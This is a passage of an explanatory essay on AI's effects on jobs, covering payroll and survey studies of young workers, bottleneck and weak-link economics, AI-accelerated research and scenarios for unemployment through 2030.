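The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Software developers and customer service representatives are highly exposed, and nursing aides are not.

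Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers show no comparable gap.

This 19% is not directly comparable with the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in November 2025. The earlier estimate adjusted for shocks that hit all of a firm's workers, such as a fall in its sales, while the new one simply compares growth rates. The gap by the simple measure was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations. After that change, the estimates that adjust for firm-level shocks still point in the same direction but depend more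 on modeling choices. This weakens the case that the gap arises within firms, and therefore the case that AI causes it.

The gap comes from hiring, as firms are recruiting fewer junior programmers but mostly not dismissing those they already have. Both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022, and among young workers departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California. Base pay has not diverged the way employment has.

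Anthropic publishes data on which occupational tasks people bring to its chatbot Claude, and whether they hand the task over or work on it with Claude's help. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people mostly use Claude as a helper. The task model would predict this split, which is harder to explain if AI has nothing to do with the decline. However, Claude users may not be typical of their occupations.

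The sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations to represent the country, and it shows a larger gap than national surveys do. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the loss would barely show in total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 percentage points among young workers in those two groups amounts to at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% across the sample over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

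### Graduates, France and Anthropic's own research

If young people cannot get a first job, their unemployment rate should rise. Fairlie and Wu looked for this rise in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education, focusing on June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers.

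Fairlie and Wu found no spike in young graduates' unemployment, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, whom the official rate excludes. Including them made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

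The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Fairlie and Wu measure whether graduates have work, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure what kind of work young people have. A graduate who hoped to write software but ended up managing a café adds to the decline in exposed occupations but not to unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of that decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. This is somewhat reassuring about unemployment, but less so about whether a degree still leads to the career it used to.

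Fairlie and Wu's method could also miss a real effect. A monthly household survey contains few recent graduates, so a modest increase in their unemployment can be hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Their baseline is the previous four years, and the gap in the payroll data was already growing for most of that time. If AI had raised graduate unemployment a little each year, comparing 2026 with 2025 would show only the latest year's increase.

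France shows a pattern like the American one. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France, that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Contract terminations had fallen too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. These results make a purely American cause less likely, but the pandemic and the interest rate rises of 2022 and 2023 affected both countries. The fall in permanent hiring could also partly mean that young people are getting temporary contracts instead.

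In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, summarized 18 months of the company's research (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). He reported that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs. He also did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

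McCrory's employer has an interest in reassuring the public, but its chief executive, Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. McCrory's data show no sign of such a rise, but they do not refute the forecast because that period has not ended. A greater weakness is that US statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job, which graduates who have never worked do not have. McCrory's comparison can therefore easily miss the people Brynjolfsson and colleagues are worried about.

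Other American studies also disagree. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) contrasts two of them. Johnston and Makridis found that, up to 2024, employment was growing in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker used government records and found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, though after adjustment, some of the trends may have started before the release. Both findings can be true, since a growing sector can hire fewer beginners.

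AI progress on the Remote Labor Index should affect freelancers early, because the index's projects come from the freelance market. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is moving between services and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and more hours. This shift helps designers who have learned to work with AI, but it hurts those whose clients now make their own logos.

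### The job market in late 2026

The American job market as a whole looks healthy, if sluggish. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, and that 80.7% of people of prime working age had a job. Berger considers the loss of 6,000 jobs that month ordinary noise, though revisions also took 78,000 off earlier figures. He also doubts that the labor force is shrinking yet, despite the drop in the November figures. When few people join the labor force, an economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment low, so weak job growth is not in itself a sign that machines are replacing people.

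An international survey of executives, summarized by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, also suggests little change. Although 78% of firms used AI, the executives reported close to zero net effect on employment over the past three years. They estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth.

Layoff announcements make the effect look more dramatic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports nearly 21,000 such cuts in November, the most since May. It also reports that employers outside technology made more of the cuts, with layoffs rising in consumer goods and insurance. Still,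 100,000 job cuts equal only about 0.06% of the 163.6 million employed Americans.

These counts are weak evidence because they rely on the reasons employers give for layoffs, and employers may have an incentive to blame AI. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that AI is the reason for layoffs than admit the mistake. Andreessen, the investor, has called AI a scapegoat for downsizing and said that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He has a financial interest in AI companies, but the Remote Labor Index scores from that period give his claim some support. A firm may also lay people off because it expects AI to do their work later, or because it needs the money to spend on AI. In both cases, AI contributes to the layoff even though it has not taken over the work.

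The counts can also be too low. A company that wants to avoid bad publicity may blame "restructuring" instead of AI, and one that stops replacing junior staff who leave has no layoffs to announce. If AI's main effect so far is on hiring, layoff announcements will miss it. They also leave out any jobs that AI creates, so they don't show the net effect on employment.

### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

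Entry-level hiring has weakened, but other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release may also have contributed. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for expansion, and firms that stop expanding usually stop hiring beginners first. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have hired less afterward to compensate. Remote work could also have reduced entry-level hiring if managers find beginners hard to train from a distance, or if firms can move remote jobs abroad.

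Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, accounting for other differences between them. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms that appear in the data from 2018 on.

| Differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | ±7 |
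| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain the gap poorly. Controlling for them hardly changes it, and it has kept widening long after rates peaked. Over-hiring isn't a very good explanation either. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations.

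Remote work explains a little more. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in 2026 was higher in occupations that can be done remotely. These are often the same occupations that AI can help with, because work that can be done on a computer suits both, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The most serious alternative explanation is that employers want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Controlling for education halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. But AI is particularly good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so AI itself may be reducing demand for graduates. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors AI as an explanation, but the data cannot show which explanation is right.

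Another possibility is that employers in general are reluctant to hire or fire, which mainly hurts young people looking for a first job. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so their recruits start work later, and a hiring freeze would affect 22- to 25-year-olds more in those occupations than in others. But 18- to 21-year-olds show a similar divergence, which weakens this explanation, though their sample is smaller and more volatile.

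AI is probably part of the explanation, though how large a part is much less certain. None of the other explanations easily accounts for a decline that is concentrated among the young, follows the tasks people hand over to AI, and keeps growing.

### A small effect or an early one

The small overall effect fits two different views of AI. The first is that AI is a useful tool that saves workers some time and changes little else. The productivity figures support this view. If AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth for three years, output per worker is about 0.6% higher than it would have been. By Bessen's rule, an industry with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 would then lose only about 0.3% of its jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at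 the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

The other view is that it is too soon to see much effect on jobs. The payroll data end in June 2026 and Fairlie and Wu's in August, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November. The employment studies therefore measure the effects of much weaker AI than firms can now buy, and firms take time to reorganize around a new tool. Firms' use of AI is also still growing fast. Newsroom America reported in December that weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November 2026. The executives in the survey expect AI's contribution to productivity growth to triple to 0.6 percentage points a year over the next three years, though executives' forecasts of this kind have been wrong before.

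The age pattern should help distinguish these views. If the effect is early, the gap should spread to older workers as AI learns to do more than beginners' tasks. There may already be a hint of this among 26- to 30-year-olds. At firms in the data since 2018, their employment grew 4.8 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, which could be chance. At firms in the data since 2021, the gap was 7.4 points, which probably isn't chance. If AI matters little, these gaps should stop growing or close.

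Another sign would be a sustained rise in departures from exposed jobs alone, which would suggest that firms had moved from hiring fewer people to replacing the ones they have. So far, departures have fallen in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. A general recovery in hiring should bring back jobs for junior programmers and analysts if caution about the economy is keeping beginners out, but those jobs should stay scarce if AI is doing their work.

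It is hard to measure AI's effect on jobs by comparing firms that adopt it with firms that don't. Early adopters may be growing faster anyway, which would hide job losses, and a firm may cut hiring in anticipation of AI before it uses any. An adopter can also take business from its competitors, so that it gains jobs while the industry loses them. The most convincing evidence would come from firms that introduced AI in some offices before others, for reasons unrelated to how those offices were doing, and kept records of hiring, pay and output in each. If output per worker rose and junior hiring fell only in the offices that had AI, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation.

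## Bottlenecks and slow adoption as grounds for optimism

AI's test results have improved far faster than its effects on employment and productivity. One explanation is that most products require many different tasks, and AI has sped up only some of them. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has used this idea to argue quantitatively that AI will transform the economy slowly. Other researchers expect delays because organizations change slowly, AI agents work badly together, or people have to check AI's work.

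### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The other parts, however good, could not make up for that failure. Economists call a part or task like this a weak link.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea to computers. People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that someone in 1970 who learned how cheap computing would become could reasonably have predicted mass obsolescence, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

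Jones is hopeful for workers because bottlenecks "are the source of scarcity and hence earn high returns". In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Jones thinks that automating 75% of the tasks in such a job can raise its pay. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

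The argument therefore holds only if tasks are poor substitutes for one another and people keep some of the tasks essential to production.

### How much one missing task costs

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose it is 0.5, and that people do all the work at first. Each task has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Output is 1 divided by a sum, to which each task contributes its weight squared divided by its quantity. If each task's quantity starts out equal to its weight, the sum is 1 and so is output.

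Now suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of some tasks, whose weights add up to *a*. Dividing by an unlimited quantity gives zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum. The sum falls to 1 − *a*, so output rises to 1/(1 − *a*). If the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, the quantity of each also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), and output rises to 1/(1 − *a*)².

| Share of tasks AI supplies without limit | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
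|---|---|---|
| 2%, about software's share of GDP | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Unlimited free software would therefore make the economy only about 2% richer, or 4% if the programmers found other work.

AI's work is free in this example, so all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. When AI takes over half the tasks, each of these people earns four times as much as before, whether the displaced workers stay idle (half the workforce shares an output of 2) or find new work (the whole workforce shares an output of 4). The outcome matters far more to the displaced workers, who earn nothing in the first case and four times their old wage in the second.

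As *a* approaches 100%, wages grow without limit. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because it would require dividing by zero. A person can then earn no more than the cost of the AI that could replace her, which in this example is nothing. Wages therefore stay extremely high as long as one essential task still needs a human, and they collapse when that task is automated.

Real AI needs chips and electricity, so the example overstates how well workers would do. In Korinek and Suh's models, where machines are scarce, wages can collapse before automation is complete.

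### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity at 0.3, which makes weak links limit output even more. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth. This calculation assumes the displaced office workers stay idle. If those workers instead doubled the labor available for all other human tasks, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50%.

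Jones and Tonetti prepared for their simulation of the future by combining official productivity statistics with ChatGPT's estimates of when machines took over each task. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in a given year. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. These improvements helped mainly because people kept finding new tasks for machines. If firms had never automated another task after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the output it gets from given amounts of labor and capital.

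In the simulations, automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti ran them at two speeds.

| | AI continues the historical pattern | Every industry automates as the computer industry has |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
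| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income reflects the model's lack of limits on energy or land and is not a prediction. The fast simulation also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the historical rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two paths as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

The optimism is based on a slow path to explosive growth. *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk at Princeton, puts the delay at 75 years, which might give humanity time to deal with inequality, political economy and the existential risks of AI.

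The outcome after the delay depends on whether machines ever take over the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest some that people may keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If people always keep 3% of tasks, workers eventually receive all income and growth drops to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. If machines take over everything, growth explodes and all income goes to capital. Yet on the slow path GDP looks the same for the next 75 years in both cases, so growth statistics could look reassuring for decades without showing whether workers would end up with all of the income or none of it.

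Jones also points out that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits. Improving a financial system requires strengthening many links, but a criminal with a very capable AI hacker only needs to break one.

### Is the elasticity below 1?

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. If AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, output rises by 14% if the elasticity is 0.25 and by half if it is 0.5, and output more than triples if it is 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or above, output becomes infinite because enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

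Jones and Tonetti have good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks has been below 1. One survey of the research finds an average estimate of 0.3 for the elasticity between capital and labor, and two recent studies give figures between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates include firms' ability to automate more tasks when prices change, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. The income share of computers also points to a low elasticity. It rose to about 4.3% of business income around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is what should happen when something becomes abundant but can't replace what remains scarce. If AI pushed that share up sharply, it would suggest that computers were taking over new tasks as well as doing their old ones more cheaply.

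However, all this evidence comes from machines that needed people to direct them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that numbers fitted to more than forty years of data will stay the same as AI improves. For example, AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose promising experiments, which would change how fast research produces ideas in the model. Customers can also avoid some bottlenecks. A restaurant can't replace its cook with more tables, but a diner who finds restaurants too expensive can buy a ready meal.

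The historical estimates are fragile too. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum advantage in private business is 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the measurement "heroic".

Even so, the premise that the elasticity is below 1 is sounder than the premise that people will keep the scarce tasks. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts that bottlenecks will limit growth after 2030 but expects most of them to involve things like energy rather than human labor. He expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person to arrive around the end of this decade, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. His timetable for robots is far more speculative than Jones and Tonetti's data. But his point about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that timetable, because if electricity is the scarce input, the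 high returns go to the owners of power stations rather than to workers.

### Organizations change slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products developers build with them, and the adoption of those products. A new model can appear within months. Turning it into a reliable product for hospitals takes longer, and hospitals take longer still to change their procedures, staffing and legal responsibilities to suit it.

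Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else in place. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line and retrained their workers. The international survey of executives fits this pattern, since most of their firms used AI but had gained little productivity from it.

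A new company can skip the redesign because it has no old factory. It can hire three people to supervise AI agents instead of persuading three hundred to change how they work, and if its prices are lower, established firms must copy it or lose customers. Startups built around AI have about 25% fewer staff than comparable startups, according to 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026). The difference is substantial, but these startups are still far from operating without people. New firms also can't avoid every bottleneck. A startup that designs drugs with AI still needs clinical trials, and one that offers automated surgery needs a license, insurers and willing patients.

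Adoption can also be fast where it requires little reorganization. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect hospitals and governments to keep their staff for a while, but it is much less reassuring for a freelance illustrator, whose clients can switch to an image generator in an afternoon.

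### AI agents that work badly together

Workers on large projects have to divide up the work and pass results to one another. *The Economics of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind essay by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), therefore distinguishes an AI's skill at individual tasks (competence) from how well several agents work together (coordination). It argues that the economy changes most when AI crosses thresholds in coordination, which most benchmarks don't measure.

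In the accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), greater competence raises output per worker in a firm of any size, while better coordination raises the size at which the firm works best. In one example, two firms of six human programmers produce 59.5 units in total. A single firm of twelve produces 57.2, because it loses more to friction than it gains from dividing the work more finely.

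AI agents now have the same problem. According to 新智元, doubling the number of agents in a team multiplies its output by only about 1.4 to 1.6, and an AI-only firm in the model works best with about seven copies. The paper calls AI "supercooperative" if output per member keeps rising as the team grows. An AI-only firm could then keep growing until it supplied a whole market.

Until then, poor coordination protects jobs better than it protects pay. The paper simulates an economy of six programmers, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both programming and writing but help the others work together.

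| AI available | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as these people's average when they work alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than every specialist at individual tasks, no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

In the second row all fourteen people still have jobs, but the specialists have lost 30% of their pay. Their skill was valuable because it was scarce, and it no longer is, since anyone can rent another copy of the AI. In the third row the coordinators earn more than the specialists, though far less than they did without AI. Being the bottleneck improves a worker's position relative to other workers, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage.

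Imas concludes that AI's impact "will likely show up in wages before market structure or employment". The evidence so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite order in payroll data, where young people's employment in exposed occupations fell while base pay hardly diverged. But 新智元 also cites a 4.2% fall in starting pay in affected occupations. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may respond by hiring fewer beginners first, and the model leaves this out.

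In the simulations, mixed firms replace their specialists gradually if the AI already coordinates well and its competence improves. But if its competence is already high and its coordination improves, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI crosses a threshold, then all lose them at once. Steady employment would therefore be weak evidence that a coordination bottleneck would last.

### Checking what AI has done

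Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to become scarce. The cost of having AI do something falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on the time of people who know what to look for. They think generative AI succeeded first at chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge those in seconds. A two-year supply chain plan takes far longer to judge.

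If output is worthless until someone has checked it, cheaper AI should increase the demand for expert checkers. Catalini and colleagues also expect jobs for people who decide AI's goals and people who accept legal liability for its actions. Such work would support human control as well as employment, provided that the checkers could reject the output.

But firms can choose not to check AI's output. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for $1, and a lawyer charges $200 to review it. One draft in a hundred contains a mistake that would cost the firm $10,000. The expected loss is $100, so the firm saves money by sending the draft out unread. If the same mistake also costs other people $30,000, the total expected loss is $400, and the review would have been worthwhile. A law that made the firm pay for all the damage would give it a reason to hire the lawyer. Without such a law, firms could release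 more AI output than anyone could verify and trust.

The supply of experts may shrink as well. People learn to spot a bad contract by drafting many ordinary ones, and Catalini and colleagues fear that automating this work will leave the next generation without that experience. The fall in entry-level hiring is consistent with their worry. Experts also weaken their own position when they record their judgments as training data. Firms could use one AI to check another, but both may miss the same errors.

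This bottleneck will last longer for some kinds of work than others. A programmer can write an automatic test to check immediately whether code gives the right answer. Nobody has such a test for whether a merger will turn out well, so the case that human checking will last is stronger for mergers.

### AI as a way around the bottlenecks

Jones expects high pay for workers who do bottleneck tasks, but that pay would also give companies a reason to automate those tasks, which would help to end it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern. Coey objects that firms would direct research at the tasks holding them back. If kindergarten teachers became the last scarce workers in a vastly richer economy and were paid accordingly, inventing a robot teacher would be enormously profitable.

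Coey's other main objection is that the model does not distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. It also treats human labor as growing slowly, although companies can add AI workers about as fast as they can build the computers to run them. But one of Coey's suggestions favors workers. If people and machines do the bottleneck tasks together, better machines could also make people more productive at them. Coey has not built a model with any of these changes, so it is unknown how much faster growth would be.

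There is now evidence that AI speeds up its own development. After eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's staff and internal data, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

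Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The factor falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The measure also covers well-specified tasks, whereas weak links tend to be tasks that nobody can specify well.

AI research also has weak links. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR gives the example of a researcher who spends half her time writing code. If the other half of her work is strictly necessary, instant code can at most double her output. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Progress seems to have doubled anyway, which suggests that weak links can slow this feedback without stopping it.

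### How good are the forecasts?

Other measures also point to faster progress, though less uniformly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times faster than earlier models on three measures, but showed no acceleration on a fourth. Progress also gets harder to measure as models become too capable for the tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports an estimate of the longest software task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

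Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

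This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that AI will not master a particular skill for decades, including the skills on Jones and Tonetti's list. It is a poorer guide to how fast hospitals reorganize or courts accept new evidence. AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasts predicted, but their effect on total employment has stayed small, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

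Some people who follow AI closely still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

### Lasting employment or only time

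Even at Erdil's date of 2040, someone who is 30 in 2026 will be only 44, more than twenty years from a typical retirement. On Jones and Tonetti's slow path, the same person could finish their career before the economy looked very different. The bottleneck arguments all imply that the transition will take time, but their estimates of how long differ by decades.

Extra time is valuable if people use it. A radiologist can retrain much more easily over ten years than over two, and a parliament has more time to change the tax system. Time also lets capital accumulate, which in Korinek and Suh's models can keep wages growing while automation continues. Workers need not all keep the same jobs, but those who are displaced must be able to do the remaining tasks.

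Slow organizations, clumsy teams of agents and expensive checking are problems that companies can make money by solving, so they support only a forecast of delay. Weak links would support lasting employment only if people permanently kept some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti try different values for the share of tasks that machines never learn, because the historical record fits all of them, so their data do not show that people will keep such tasks. AGI in the wide sense would be able to do all, or nearly all, tasks. People would then keep work only if they remained worth hiring for tasks AI could also do, if customers insisted on a person, or if the law reserved the work for one.

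## How fast automation could cause mass unemployment

Bottlenecks and slow organizations may give workers time to adjust. Without that time, the speed of automation alone could cause mass unemployment, even in an economy that will eventually have enough jobs for everyone.

Suppose AI displaces ten million American workers, and each needs six months to find another job. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, about half a million of these workers are unemployed at any time, or 0.3% of the labor force. If the losses all come within one year, the number reaches five million, or 2.9%. The search would then probably take longer than six months, because ten times as many displaced workers would be competing for jobs.

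### Why workers and wages adjust slowly

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models these delays for the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published it in September. Charles Jones developed the weak-link argument, and his co-author Peter McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics.

The model uses the task framework and divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest do other work, such as construction, repairs, cooking and driving. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group, so people who lose cognitive jobs have to look for work in the other group. The division is crude, since registered nurses count as cognitive workers even though Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to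 the model, gives nursing as an example of a job that displaced programmers could move into.

Workers find it hard to change occupational groups. In American data from the 2010s, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. The figure was 28% for sales and office workers and 10% for managers and professionals. To match the overall pattern, a search outside a worker's own group is only 17% as effective in the model as a search within it. Employers in the growing occupations also need time to recruit and train people, so they advertise only some of the extra jobs each month.

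Wages could in principle fall until firms wanted to keep everyone, but firms rarely cut the pay of existing staff. If real wages fall only through inflation, closing a large gap between current pay and that level can take a decade. New recruits' pay is much more flexible, and employers cut pay more often in the crises of 2009 and 2020. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that pay for cognitive work closes half the gap each year. Until the gap closes, firms employ fewer people than want the work.

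### Three scenarios for 2030

The scenarios all start from the researchers' estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work. They diverge because of different assumptions about 2030.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
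| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching in the other group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work done with AI. In the extreme scenario this is 30%, or nearly half of all cognitive work. The last row falls because many people would be looking for work at once, before other occupations had created enough jobs. The 8% and 4% are assumptions, since AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure them.

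| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
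| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, the economy would boom and unemployment would be fairly ordinary. Growth would be 5.4%, higher than in the best year of the dot-com boom. Only about 2.5% of all workers would have to leave cognitive work by 2030, and most of them would have found jobs elsewhere by then. In the extreme scenario, total unemployment would be higher than after the 2008 financial crisis, when the annual rate peaked at just under 10%.

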